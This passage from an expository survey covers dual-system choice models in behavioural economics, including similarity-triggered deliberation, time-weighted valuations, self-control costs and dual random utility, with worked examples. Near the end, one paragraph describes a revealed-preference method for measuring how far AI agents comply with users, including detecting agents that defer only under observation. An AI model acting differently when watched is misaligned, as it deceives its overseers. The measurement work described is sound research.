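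The algorithm finds intuitive choices through cycles. A strict preference cannot produce a cycle, so at least one choice in every cycle is a repetition. The choice from the most familiar menu must be a repetition, because if θ were high enough for her to deliberate there, she would have deliberated on every menu in the cycle. In the cycle formed by menus 2 and 3, that is the choice from menu 2. Menus 2 and 6 form another cycle and are equally familiar, so the choice from menu 6 was also a repetition. Menu 6 has a familiarity of 0.60, so θ is below 0.60, and she also repeated a choice at menu 8, which is equally familiar.

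The algorithm has now labelled all eight choices correctly and placed θ between 0.50 and 0.60. The deliberate choices imply that she prefers 1 to options 3 to 7, 2 to options 4, 7 and 8, and 3 to options 4, 5 and 6. The working paper adds that she prefers 1 to 2, but this does not follow, because menu 6 is the only one where she chose 1 when 2 was also available, and there she was repeating a past choice.

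The algorithm can leave many choices unlabeled. If a customer buys the same brand on every visit, her first purchase is deliberate, but the later ones contain no cycle and no new option, so the analyst cannot tell whether she likes the brand or has stopped thinking about it.

To test the model, Cerigioni weakens the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids all cycles. The weaker condition, *Link-Consistency*, forbids only cycles in which the algorithm labels every choice deliberate. Cerigioni proves that, for a given similarity function, some ranking and threshold fit the data if and only if Link-Consistency holds.

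Some behaviour refutes the model whatever similarity function it uses. Suppose a person chooses 3 from {1, 3} and later chooses 1 from the same pair, each for the first time. Both choices must then be deliberate, but they contradict each other. People often switch like this, as in the repeated choices between gambles that Rieskamp and colleagues review. If each gamble appeared in only one pair, every such switch would refute the model. An experimenter would need to add random errors to the model before fitting it to such data.

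### Inertia, order and decoys

The model predicts that people stick with a choice even when better options appear, as on menu 2, and that the order of menus matters. If she had seen menu 2 first, she would have chosen option 1 from the six available. She could not have repeated that choice on menu 1, so she would have deliberated and chosen option 3. She would then have chosen the best option from each menu.

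Inertia can build up through small changes because the intuitive system compares the current menu with all past menus, including those where the person was already repeating herself. Suppose the same person takes 5 from {5, 6, 7}, and a shop then adds 4, 3, 2 and 1, one at a time. Each new menu is at least 0.75 similar to the one before, so she still takes 5 when all seven options are available. If the shop had added all four at once, the similarity would have been 3/7, and she would have deliberated and taken 1.

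A decoy has no effect on someone without relevant experience, because she follows her ranking, but it can have a large effect on someone with a history. Suppose a person prefers x to y and y to d, where d is a decoy clearly worse than y, and has already chosen y from {y, d}. The menu {x, y} has a similarity of 1/3 to {y, d}, below her threshold θ of 0.55, so she follows her ranking and takes x. The menu {x, y, d} has a similarity of 2/3, above the threshold, so she repeats her past choice and takes y. Adding d moves her choice from x to y, which breaks regularity. The cause is her past choice, so the same would happen if d resembled x.

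Under the model, a person with no earlier choices cannot choose in a cycle when she faces each of three pairs once. In a cycle, she would choose each option exactly once, so no choice could repeat an earlier one. All three would have to follow her ranking, which cannot cycle.

### Prices that rise faster than they fall

Cerigioni applies the model to the puzzle of why prices tend to rise when costs rise but not to fall when costs fall. Peltzman (2000), whom Cerigioni cites, found this pattern in about two thirds of markets. In the model, buyers compare today's prices with yesterday's. When prices rise, a buyer who spent her whole budget cannot afford the same purchases, so she has to reconsider. When prices fall, she can still afford them, and after a small cut she may repeat them without noticing that one seller has become cheaper.

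Two firms compete on price over two periods. Producing one unit costs each firm 1 in the first period. In the second, each firm's cost independently rises to 1 + β or falls to 1 − β. Suppose β is 0.2 and the two outcomes are equally likely. A firm whose cost rises has to charge 1.2. If both costs fall to 0.8, ordinary competition would push both prices down to 0.8. But a firm that cuts its price earns less from each existing customer and gains only the buyers who notice, so both firms may prefer to keep their first-period price. The firms compete for this later profit in the first period. Cerigioni's formula gives a first-period price of about 0.847, below the cost of 1.

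The result depends on how many buyers notice a cut. Cerigioni considers the similarity function 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the old and new pairs of prices. Suppose buyers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one firm cuts its price by 0.01, the similarity is 0.99, and only the 1 percent of buyers with thresholds above 0.99 notice. The firm's profit falls from 2.8 to 2.2 percent of buyers' total budget, so it does not cut.

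When costs fall by more, firms can make price cuts that more buyers notice, so the asymmetry can disappear. This agrees with Peltzman's finding that prices respond less asymmetrically where cost shocks are large. Cerigioni argues that models of consumer search cannot explain this finding. However, the prediction holds only if each firm expects the other to keep its price, and an ordinary equilibrium with prices equal to costs may also exist.

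The similarity formula also depends on the unit of measurement. If the same prices are expressed in hundredths, a cut of 0.01 becomes a distance of 1 and the similarity falls to one half. Half the buyers then notice the cut, which raises the firm's profit to 3.3 percent of the budget, so the firm lowers its price. A claim about sticky prices therefore needs evidence on how buyers judge price changes.

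### Reasoning only when memory is uncertain

In Cerigioni's model, the threshold is a fixed trait. Ilut and Valchev (2023), in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, instead derive the decision to deliberate from its costs and benefits. A person knows her situation, such as how much money she has, but not the best action in it. She remembers the conclusions of her past deliberations and the situations in which she reached them. Her intuitive answer is an estimate that gives more weight to conclusions from similar situations, and she knows how uncertain it is. She deliberates only if this uncertainty exceeds the cost of thinking, and stops once it has fallen to that cost.

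For example, suppose her uncertainty, measured as a variance, is 1 before she thinks, and the cost of thinking is 0.25. She deliberates until her uncertainty falls to 0.25. If she meets the same situation again, she repeats her answer. If she meets a new situation and expects its best answer to have a correlation of 0.9 with the old one, she starts with an uncertainty of 0.39, and the new deliberation gets a weight of 36 percent in her answer. With a correlation of 0.5, it gets 69 percent. Deliberation increases gradually as situations become less familiar, whereas Cerigioni's person switches from repeating to deliberating at a single point.

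Whether the person deliberates depends on her own uncertainty rather than her actual error, so she can be confidently wrong for a long time. Ilut and Valchev call one such case a *learning trap*. Someone who overestimates how much she should spend when she is poor runs down her savings and stays near her borrowing limit. Her situation hardly changes, so she never has a reason to think again. Their model reproduces the large share of households that stay close to zero wealth, which is hard to explain with standard models of saving.

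Ilut and Valchev also cite studies in which people who move house reconsider how they travel, use energy and exercise. Both models predict this, but moving also changes the length of a commute and the cost of heating, so even someone who always deliberated would change her behaviour.

In *Behavioral Sticky Prices*, Rebelo, Santana and Teles (2025) use Ilut and Valchev's approach to explain the same pricing puzzle as Cerigioni. Some firms benefit from buyers' mistakes, and they keep their prices fixed because an unfamiliar price might make customers reconsider. When costs rise a lot, all firms have to raise prices to avoid losses. When costs fall, the firms that benefit from mistakes keep their prices fixed, so the average price falls slowly. An unfamiliar price can prompt deliberation whether it is higher or lower, so the asymmetry comes from firms avoiding losses.

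Rebelo and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which kept its standard subscription at $7.99 from 2010 to 2014 and then raised it only for new subscribers. Existing subscribers paid the old price for two more years. A firm that feared angering its customers might do the same.

### Evidence on repeated choice

People can repeat a choice without acting automatically. Commenting on a study of habit in canned tuna purchases, Pakes (2023) lists other possible causes, including learning, sunk costs and lasting differences in taste that the analyst cannot see. *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* notes that repetition can also be efficient, because searching for alternatives to a good option wastes time and money.

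Experimenters can separate these causes by making repetition the wrong choice. In *Inertia and Decision Making*, Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016) had 45 students draw a ball from one of two urns and then draw again, and paid them for each winning ball. The best strategy was to stay with the same urn after a win and switch after a loss. Students made the wrong second choice 10 percent of the time after a win and 22 percent after a loss. When they had chosen the first urn themselves, they were slower after a loss, averaging 1.05 seconds compared with 0.84 after a win.

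The slower responses suggest that an urge to repeat competed with a calculation running at the same time. This fits the parallel account of the two systems better than Cerigioni's rule, in which a person deliberates only if she has nothing familiar to repeat. The error rates are harder to interpret because staying was wrong only after a loss. When the experimenters dictated the first draw, students had no choice of their own to repeat, but their errors still rose from 12 to 21 percent after a loss. Losing may therefore explain part of the effect.

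In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) varied how often people chose an option. Participants learned the value of A by choosing repeatedly between A and B, and the value of C by choosing between C and D. They then chose between A and C for the first time.

| Chance of reward, A and C | Choices while learning | Share taking C |
|---|---|---|
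| Equal | C more often than A | 73% of 94 people |
| Equal | A more often, because its pair appeared 50 times and C's 30 | 29% of 49 people |
| 60% and 76% | A and C about equally often | 50% of 30 people |
| 60% and 76% | C more often than A | 83% of 29 people |

People tended to take whichever option they had chosen more often. In the third row, the experimenters used misleading early results to make C harder to learn, so participants may also have undervalued it. But the first two rows are difficult to explain by value alone, since A and C were equally good. Cerigioni's model doesn't account for how often a person chose each option. The pair {A, C} has a similarity of 1/3 to both earlier pairs, so A and C are equally familiar. To fit the results, the model would need an added rule that people repeat their more frequent choice. Wagner and colleagues instead add a bonus for past repetition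 to each option's learned value, and their model fits better than the alternatives they tested.

Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, also find that people tend to repeat what they have done often. Seventy people steered a figure through a grid in four moves, aiming for a target score that changed from trial to trial. The model that best explained their choices combined expected reward with a count of how often each person had used each sequence of moves. The tendency to repeat varied considerably between people. Camerer and Li, in *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, propose another trigger, with habits taking over when the reward from the usual choice has been reliable.

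### When the analyst does not know what looks similar

Cerigioni's algorithm uses only the order of the similarities, so an analyst can rescale the similarity function without changing any label. But a different, equally reasonable measure can change the order. In the eight-menu example, the person might instead measure similarity by the share of *today's* options that were on the earlier menu.

Menu 3 now has a familiarity of 0.75, because three of its four options were on menu 2. The choice of 1 from menu 3 is new and therefore deliberate, so θ is at least 0.75. The choice of 3 from menu 2 has a familiarity of only 0.67, so it must be deliberate as well. The two choices contradict each other, so the analyst has to reject the model, even though the same eight choices fit it perfectly under a different measure of familiarity.

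Cerigioni extends the method to analysts who know only that some pairs of environments are more alike than others. Even an analyst who knows nothing about similarity can use first choices. In the example, these are the choices from menus 1, 3 and 4, which are enough to show that the choice from menu 2 was automatic. They also reveal every preference that the full algorithm found except that 2 is better than 8. But this analyst learns nothing about θ, and with ten options she has at most ten first choices to test the model with.

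An analyst could also estimate similarity from a population. Cerigioni assumes that people share one similarity function but differ in their thresholds. For example, people might agree that an Italian restaurant is more like a French one than a Chinese one but disagree about whether the difference matters. The analyst measures what share of the people who once chose x choose it again in a new environment, and compares this with the share of the whole population that ranks x first on the new menu. The more similar the two environments, the larger the gap should be.

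For this, the researcher must already know how preferences are distributed in the population. The people she studies must also have typical preferences, but they probably like x more than others do because they chose it deliberately the first time. She could reduce this problem by offering only x on the first occasion, so that the first choice reveals nothing about their taste.

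## Adding the two systems' valuations together

In the fixed mixture and in Cerigioni's model, a single system makes each choice. In other models by economists and psychologists, both systems contribute to every choice. Each system assigns a value to every option, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of the two values. The person can therefore choose an option that neither system ranks first, because both give it a fairly high value.

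### A weight that grows with time

Pennesi (2016), in *Deciding fast and slow*, makes the weight depend on how long a person spends in front of the menu. At time t she chooses the option x with the largest

u(x) + φ(t)v(x),

where u is the fast valuation, v is the slow one, and φ is a function that starts at 0 and never falls. If she chooses at once, she follows u alone. The longer she takes, the more v counts. Pennesi assumes that she does not control the time, as when she waits in a supermarket queue.

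Suppose the shelf beside the queue holds gum, nuts and chocolate, and φ(t) is simply the number of minutes.

| Snack | u | v | Total after 30 seconds | Total after 2 minutes | Total after 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gum | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nuts | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 7 | 9 |
| Chocolate | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

She takes gum during the first minute, nuts between the first and third minutes, and chocolate after that. Each snack's total value is a straight line in φ, and two straight lines cross at most once, so her preference between any two snacks reverses at most once. With three snacks she can switch twice, as she does here, but she never goes back to one she has stopped choosing.

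Pennesi proves that two axioms characterise the rule when the options are lotteries and the analyst records both the choice and its time. The first, *t-WARP*, requires that at any given time a single expected-utility function explains the decision maker's choices from every menu. The second, *No-cycle*, requires that if she chooses an option from a menu at one time but not at a later one, she does not choose it from that menu at any time after that. A shopper who takes gum after 30 seconds, candy after a minute and gum again after two minutes violates No-cycle.

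The rule does not require the slow valuation to be the wiser one. In Pennesi's main application, v is temptation, which weakens a shopper's resistance as she waits. The evidence comes from Houser and colleagues, who found that each extra minute in a supermarket queue raised the probability of buying a tempting snack by 0.17. Nordgren and Chou found that hungry dieters chose less tempting snacks when they had 30 seconds to decide than when they had three minutes. For an experiment by Rand and colleagues on contributions to a public good, Pennesi instead takes u to be generosity and v selfishness.

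I think this freedom weakens the rule. If choices change over time in either direction, an analyst can call the early valuation u and the late one v. Only a return to an earlier choice would count against the rule, so a good test needs at least three decision times. The public-good experiment comes closest to such a test. People gave most when they had to decide within 10 seconds, less with no time limit, and least when they had to wait at least 10 seconds. But different people faced each condition, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether anyone switched back.

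Pennesi also acknowledges contrary evidence from Dai and Fishbach, who found that people who waited before choosing between delayed rewards became more patient. A growing temptation to take the money early would make them less patient. Pennesi responds that u and v themselves may change over long waits, and that the rule applies to waits of minutes or days.

The rule gives a numerical bound on the effect of waiting. The chocolate overtakes the gum after two minutes, so if shoppers wait 30 seconds on average, at most a quarter of them choose the chocolate, whatever the distribution of waiting times. If more than a quarter waited two minutes, the average would exceed 30 seconds. A shop or regulator could use the same calculation to judge how much a deadline or a compulsory cooling-off period might change people's choices.

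### Feeling and calculation in gambles

Mukherjee (2010) adds two valuations of a gamble with a constant weight. The affective system, which plays the part of intuition, responds to how good each prize would feel but not to how likely it is. The deliberate system calculates the expected value. If a gamble has n possible prizes x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its value is

γ × (1/n) × (sum of a(xᵢ)) + (1 − γ) × k × (sum of pᵢxᵢ).

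Here γ is the weight of the affective system, a(x) is the feeling that prize x produces, and k puts the two valuations on a common scale. For gains, a(x) rises more slowly as the prize grows.

With γ = 1/2, k = 1 and a(x) = √x, a 5 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing has an affective value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and an expected value of 5, so its total value is 5. Five dollars for certain has an affective value of only 2.24 and a total value of 3.62, so the decision maker prefers the gamble. She would give it up only for a certain payment of about $7.30 or more.

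If the chance of winning rises to 95 percent, the affective value stays at 5 and the expected value becomes 95, for a total of 50. A sure $95 is worth 52.4, so she prefers it to the gamble, and she would accept as little as about $90.50 instead of gambling. The formula therefore reproduces a common experimental finding that people overvalue long shots and undervalue near-certainties.

Equal weights can give a worse gamble a higher value, though. Splitting the 5 percent chance of $100 into a 2.5 percent chance of $100 and a 2.5 percent chance of $99 produces a gamble that is never better and sometimes worse. But two of its three outcomes are attractive prizes, compared with one of two in the original, so its affective value rises from 5 to 6.65 and its total from 5 to 5.81. A person who follows the formula would therefore pay to exchange the original gamble for the worse one.

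In *Risk as Challenge*, Shye and Haber (2019) argue that the two systems work in sequence rather than in parallel. The automatic system first picks the gamble with the better chance of winning, and the analytic system then considers whether the other gamble's larger prize justifies abandoning it. They combine the prizes and probabilities into one index of how hard it is to abandon the safer gamble. Among 126 people who answered 44 problems, the correlation between this index and the popularity of the bolder gamble was −0.92 for gains and −0.93 for losses. The index predicts choices very well, but because it predicts only the final choice, it cannot establish the order in which people think.

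### One function at a time

In both models, an option's total value at a given moment does not depend on what else is on the menu. The person ranks all options on one scale and takes the highest, as someone with a single preference would. Her choices therefore cannot cycle, and adding a decoy or an extreme option changes her choice only if she picks the added option. An analyst who sees only choices made at one moment cannot tell whether they come from one valuation or two. Neuroscience has not settled whether the brain has one decision system or two, and Rustichini (2008) finds evidence for both sides in a review of the debate, *Dual or unitary system*.

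Random decision times make choices random, so context effects might seem to have a way in. Suppose the shopper decides within one minute on 55 percent of her visits, within two minutes on 65 percent and within three minutes on 90 percent. The switching points fix her choices:

| Menu | Gum | Nuts | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum, nuts | 55% | 45% | – |
| Gum, chocolate | 65% | – | 35% |
| Nuts, chocolate | – | 90% | 10% |
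| All three | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Majority choices in pairs still cannot cycle. At least half of her decisions take no longer than her median decision time, and at least half take at least that long. Suppose she would choose x over y at the median time. Because she switches between them at most once as decision time increases, she also chooses x at every shorter time or at every longer time, so x wins at least half of her choices. The majority choice in every pair therefore agrees with her ranking at the median time, and a single ranking cannot cycle. The fixed mixture can produce weak cycles because it has no such ranking.

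*Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) studies the general class to which Pennesi's random-time rule belongs. In these models, the possible rankings can be ordered so that any two options swap places at most once. Pennesi's rule orders them by time. The paper characterises the class with regularity and a condition called *Centrality*. If three options are in order from one end to the other, Centrality requires that adding the option at one end to a choice between the other two leaves the share of the option at the opposite end unchanged.

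Centrality is nearly the opposite of a compromise effect. When chocolate joins gum and nuts, gum keeps its 55 percent and chocolate's 10 percent comes entirely from the nuts. The odds of nuts against gum fall from 9:11 to 7:11, even though nuts are now the middle option. Adding a decoy that is worse than the nuts on both valuations leaves every other share the same, because the shopper would not choose it at any time. So the rule cannot produce even the relative attraction effect that the fixed mixture can match.

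The rule does better on stochastic transitivity. Gum and chocolate change places after two minutes, between the switching points of one and three minutes for the neighbouring pairs. The probability that she chooses gum over chocolate must therefore lie between the probabilities for those pairs, 55 and 90 percent, and it is 65 percent. The moderate grade of transitivity allows this, but the strong grade would require at least 90 percent. Real choices often violate the strong grade too, but some also violate the moderate one, as with the three gambles that Rieskamp and colleagues describe. No single person who followed Pennesi's rule could produce that pattern, though a group whose members had different valuations could.

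### The cost of resisting

Models of self-control also add two valuations, but they start from a person's wish to avoid temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian meal to a hamburger. At lunchtime she craves the hamburger and can resist it only with effort. She therefore prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal to one that serves both, and prefers either to one that serves only hamburgers. If resisting took no effort, she would not care whether the hamburger was available.

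Let u be the value she gives each dish in advance and v its temptation. The *temptation forgone* by choosing x is the difference between the highest v on the menu and v(x). In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she chooses the dish with the largest

u(x) − (highest v on the menu − v(x)).

The highest v is the same whichever dish she considers, so she chooses the dish with the largest u + v. This is Pennesi's rule with φ equal to 1. Pennesi suggests interpreting φ as the utility the diner loses for each unit of temptation she forgoes, which rises as she waits. A hamburger she does not order makes her worse off but never changes which of the other dishes she picks.

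The result depends on the assumption that the cost of resisting is proportional to the temptation forgone. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, drop this assumption. They model a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which cares only about the present. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost to both. They prove that this game leads to the same choices as a single person would make by maximising long-run benefits minus a cost of self-control, and argue that this cost rises at an increasing rate as the person resists more.

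Suppose a restaurant serves salad (u = 10, v = 0), fish (u = 7, v = 4) and steak (u = 1, v = 8). Let k be the temptation forgone. The table compares a proportional cost of k/2 with a rising cost of k²/8. Both costs equal 2 when k is 4.

| Menu | Dish | k | Value with cost k/2 | Value with cost k²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, fish | Salad | 4 | **8** | **8** |
| | Fish | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Salad, fish, steak | Salad | 8 | **6** | 2 |
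| | Fish | 4 | 5 | **5** |
| | Steak | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a proportional cost of self-control, adding steak to the menu lowers the value of salad and fish by 2 each, so she still chooses salad. If the cost per unit instead rises with the amount of temptation forgone, she chooses salad from the pair but fish from the full menu. Once steak is available, even fish requires some restraint, and choosing salad instead means forgoing four more units of temptation. This adds 6 to the cost, but salad is only 3 better. Adding steak therefore takes fish from never chosen to always chosen, a violation of regularity that no random utility model can produce.

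Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, give the example of a dieter who skips dessert when only a small one is offered, but takes the small one when a large one is offered too. They also characterise the rising cost of self-control with axioms about preferences over menus.

This compromise effect is narrower than the one in experiments with cameras. The cost depends only on the most tempting option, so the middle option gains when a more tempting extreme is added to the menu, but not when a more virtuous one is added. Suppose a diner would choose steak over fish. Adding salad leaves the values of both dishes unchanged, so fish still loses to steak. In the camera experiments, buyers moved toward the middle option when an expensive camera was added. This fits the model only if the expensive camera is the tempting one. An ordinary decoy has no effect, because a dish that is worse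 than fish on both valuations cannot be the most tempting on a menu that includes fish.

A rising cost also permits choice cycles. If steak's u were 3 instead of 1, she would choose salad over fish (8 against 7), fish over steak (5 against 3) and steak over salad (3 against 2). She would make each choice with certainty, because nothing is drawn at random. The majorities in the fixed mixture were only 54.7 percent, and no random utility model allows a cycle of certain choices.

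*Willpower and compromise effect* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) replaces the rising cost with a limit. A person has a fixed stock of willpower and chooses the option with the highest u among those whose temptation forgone does not exceed that stock. With a stock of 5, the diner can choose salad over fish, which requires 4, but not over steak, which requires 8. She can still choose fish over steak. She therefore again moves from salad to fish when steak joins the menu, and her choices from pairs again cycle.

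The two versions disagree about some larger menus. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example with four options and a cost of k².

| Option | u | v | Value on the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| y | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| z | 1 | 2 | **0.75** |
| t | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

With this rising cost, a person chooses y from {y, t} but z from all four options. Someone with a willpower limit who can choose y when t is available can also choose y from the full menu, because t is still the most tempting option. She would never choose z, because she values y more.

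Masatlioglu and colleagues also show how a seller might exploit the effect. A customer booking a rental car expects to take the economy model. At the counter, the firm also offers a mid-size car and a luxury car. The luxury car is so tempting that she cannot hold out for the economy model, but she can still settle for the mid-size one. If customers overestimate their willpower, the most profitable contract often contains an option like the luxury car, which neither side expects the customer to choose and which she does not choose.

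### What experiments show about the cost

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, tested whether resisting temptation makes people worse off at all. Participants did a tedious task during which they could be tempted to read a story. Toussaert first asked them to rank menus with and without access to the story. A random draw then decided which menu each person got, so some people who wanted the story removed still had access to it. Between a quarter and a third of participants had the ranking that Gul and Pesendorfer associate with self-control. Almost all of them resisted the story when they had access, as they had expected to.

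People who resist a temptation but still want it removed are hard to explain without a cost of self-control. In standard models of present bias, a person limits her options only because she expects to give in. Among Toussaert's participants, the cost appears only in their preferences over menus, so an analyst who saw only what they did with the story would have found nothing unusual about them.

Evidence from everyday life is less favourable. According to the Columbia University lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control*, there is arguably not much demand for commitment outside the laboratory. Behavioural economists created most of the formal commitment schemes, which are fairly small. StickK, one of the best known, has recorded 424,000 commitments. However, low demand does not show that resisting temptation is effortless, because people who underestimate their future temptations would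 see no reason to commit.

None of this is evidence about whether the cost rises faster than temptation. Fudenberg and Levine rely for that on experiments in which people have to resist temptation while doing something else. Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those who memorised seven digits, 63 percent took the cake, compared with 41 percent of those who memorised two.

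A rising marginal cost of self-control explains this if memorising uses the same resource as resisting temptation. Suppose the seven digits count as two extra units of temptation forgone, whatever the diner orders. With a cost of k²/8 and only salad and fish available, the self-control cost is 36/8 = 4.5 for salad and 0.5 for fish. Salad is then worth 5.5 and fish 6.5, so she switches to fish. With a proportional cost, memorising would add the same amount to both dishes, and she would stay with salad.

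Later evidence has cast doubt on the claim that self-control draws on a limited resource. A replication led by Hagger (2016), with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants, found that an earlier effort barely reduced self-control. This weakens one argument for a rising cost of self-control, but the cake experiment concerns simultaneous demands rather than successive ones.

Payments over time provide a better test. Keren and Roelofsma asked people to choose between 100 guilders now and 110 in four weeks, and 82 percent took the money now. When each payment had only a one-half probability of arriving, 39 percent chose the earlier one. Suppose the later payment is worth 1.5 more under u, but waiting means forgoing k = 4 units of temptation. If resisting costs k²/8, the cost is 2, which exceeds the gain, so the person takes the money now. Halving the probability halves the gain from waiting to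 0.75 and the temptation forgone to 2, but it cuts the cost by three quarters to 0.5, so the person waits. A proportional cost would only halve, so the choice would not change.

Fudenberg and Levine (2011) report in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* that they learned of these data only after writing the earlier paper. They use the same reasoning to explain the Allais paradox, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Dividing both chances by four makes the $3,000 prize easier to resist. They can fit most of the data they examine with a yearly subjective interest rate of 1 to 7 percent, a relative risk aversion of about two and a short-run self that looks one day ahead.

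Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that each of these findings has several competing explanations, and that their fit to data on mental load is very sensitive to the parameters. Cox and colleagues ran experiments with fairly high stakes and argued that a simple version of the self-control model could not plausibly explain the results. Fudenberg and Levine agree that the simplest version conflicts with observed risk aversion, and add a further element to the model to fix this. Noor and Takeoka, who derive the same predictions, say that more experiments are needed before anyone can claim that rising costs of self-control explain these choices.

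Another problem, reported in *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012), is that the standard model is too sensitive to when decisions occur. Its predictions can change if the modeler inserts periods in which the person does nothing. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the future. The paper also adds a mental resource that recent self-control affects, so the cost of resisting depends on what the person has just resisted as well as on what is on the menu.

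A direct test of the rising cost would need three options, so an experimenter could extend Toussaert's design with a mildly tempting story and a very tempting one. If the cost rises, some people who ignore the mild story when it is the only distraction should read it when both are available, but nobody should do this if the cost is proportional.

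## Two rankings settled by bargaining or by a chance that varies with the menu

In models of self-control, a person adds up two valuations of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In other models, the two systems remain separate rankings. When they disagree, the person may let chance pick which ranking decides, or she may look for an option that both place reasonably high.

The algebra is the same whether the two rankings represent intuition and deliberation or something else. Manzini and Mariotti (2016), in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*, suggest a shopper who is sometimes in a hurry, a person torn between a norm and her own interest, a population with two types of customer, and a couple whose purchases do not reveal which partner made them. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, add a pair of experts, and a parent and child.

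### One of two rankings, drawn by chance

In Manzini and Mariotti's basic model, a person follows one ranking with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and chooses the option on the menu that the ranking places highest. This is the fixed mixture with a second ranking in place of the Luce rule.

Suppose a couple needs a camera. One partner, who does 70 percent of the shopping, always prefers the cheaper model. The other always prefers the better, more expensive one.

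| Menu | Cheap | Middle | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, middle | 70% | 30% | – |
| Middle, expensive | – | 70% | 30% |
| Cheap, expensive | 70% | – | 30% |
| All three | 70% | 0% | 30% |

Manzini and Mariotti prove that, unless q is one half, choice probabilities fit the model if and only if they satisfy three conditions. One is regularity. Another, *Constant Expansion*, requires that if people choose an option with the same probability from two menus, they also choose it with that probability from the two menus combined. For example, people choose the cheap camera 70 percent of the time against each rival alone and against both together.

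Under the third condition, *Negative Expansion*, if people choose an option with different probabilities from two menus, and both probabilities are below 1, they never choose it from the combined menu. The couple buys the middle camera 30 percent of the time from one pair and 70 percent of the time from the other, so a different partner buys it in each case. When all three cameras are on sale, neither partner buys it because each prefers another camera.

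If q is one half, Constant Expansion can fail, because the middle camera would get 50 percent in both pairs but 0 percent on the full menu. Manzini and Mariotti replace the condition with *Contraction Consistency*, under which an option that lowers another's probability on a large menu must also do so on every smaller menu.

The model is easy to refute because it gives at most two options in any menu a positive probability of being chosen, and every choice probability must equal 0, q, 1 − q or 1. The fixed mixture instead gives every option a positive probability. Manzini and Mariotti call their version an idealisation and expect real data to be strongly bimodal, with most choices going to two options.

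Choice cycles are also impossible unless q is one half, because the option favored by the more probable ranking is chosen more than half the time in every pair. For the same reason, an analyst can infer both rankings from choices between pairs alone. The 70-percent partner ranks x above y if the couple chooses x over y 70 or 100 percent of the time. If q is one half, this method fails. The analyst might learn that the partners disagree about a and b, and also about c and d, but not whether the same partner prefers a to b and c to d.

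Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, replaces both rankings with Luce rules and uses the mixture to study AI agents that choose on a person's behalf. One rule has the user's weights and the other the agent's own. The agent's *compliance* is the probability that it uses the user's weights. In one example, the user chooses x, y and z 50, 33 and 17 percent of the time, while the agent chooses each a third of the time. Together with the choice shares from pairs of options, these figures imply that the agent complies half the time and otherwise chooses in the proportions 17, 33 and 50. The method works because the agent's choices violate IIA unless its compliance is 0 or 1 or the two sets of weights are proportional. If the analyst sees only the agent's choices, four options are almost always enough to recover both sets of weights, but the analyst cannot tell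 which set is the user's, so a compliance of 75 percent cannot be distinguished from one of 25 percent. Suleymanov proposes comparing compliance in the laboratory and in ordinary use to measure how far an agent defers to its user only under observation.

### A chance that depends on the menu

Because the basic model obeys regularity, it cannot produce strong attraction. Manzini and Mariotti therefore let q vary with the menu, much as Masatlioglu and Vu do with the cognitive weight. For example, a tempting option may make a person more likely to follow her impulses, or one partner in a couple may take charge whenever the menu includes certain goods. They also cite Luce and Raiffa's diner, who prefers chicken to steak but switches when he learns that the restaurant serves frog legs, from which he infers something about the quality of the kitchen.

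Even when q varies with the menu, an analyst can test the model by recording only whether people choose each option never, sometimes or always. Manzini and Mariotti prove that the data fit the model for some varying q exactly when they would fit the basic model with every "sometimes" set to one half. So at most two options can have a positive share on any menu. An option that people sometimes choose from a menu must also have a positive share on every subset of that menu that contains it, and an option that they always choose must also be chosen always from those subsets.

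The model allows any cycle in pairwise choices, however strong. If each option in all three pairs is chosen some of the time, the two rankings must disagree about every pair, so one is the reverse of the other. Then q can take whatever value each pair requires. But the option in the middle of both rankings is never chosen from the full menu. Someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x 90 percent of the time will therefore, under the model, never choose one of the three when all are available. If they instead chose each option a third of the time from the full menu, that would refute the model.

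To explain the attraction effect, Manzini and Mariotti suppose that one ranking puts the target first and the competitor second, the other reverses them, and both put the decoy last. If adding the decoy raises the probability of the first ranking from 50 to 57 percent, the target's share rises by the same amount. They explain the compromise effect with the same two rankings, but here the added option is the extreme one, and it makes the ranking that favours the middle option more likely.

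This account covers more evidence than most. Manzini and Mariotti report that experimenters have also raised a target's share with decoys that are worse than both original options, and with "phantom" decoys that are better than the target but unavailable. A varying q can accommodate all of these results because the model doesn't determine which way q moves, so a decoy that resembles the target could just as well lower q. Manzini and Mariotti describe the varying probability as a "catch-all" for whatever affects choice.

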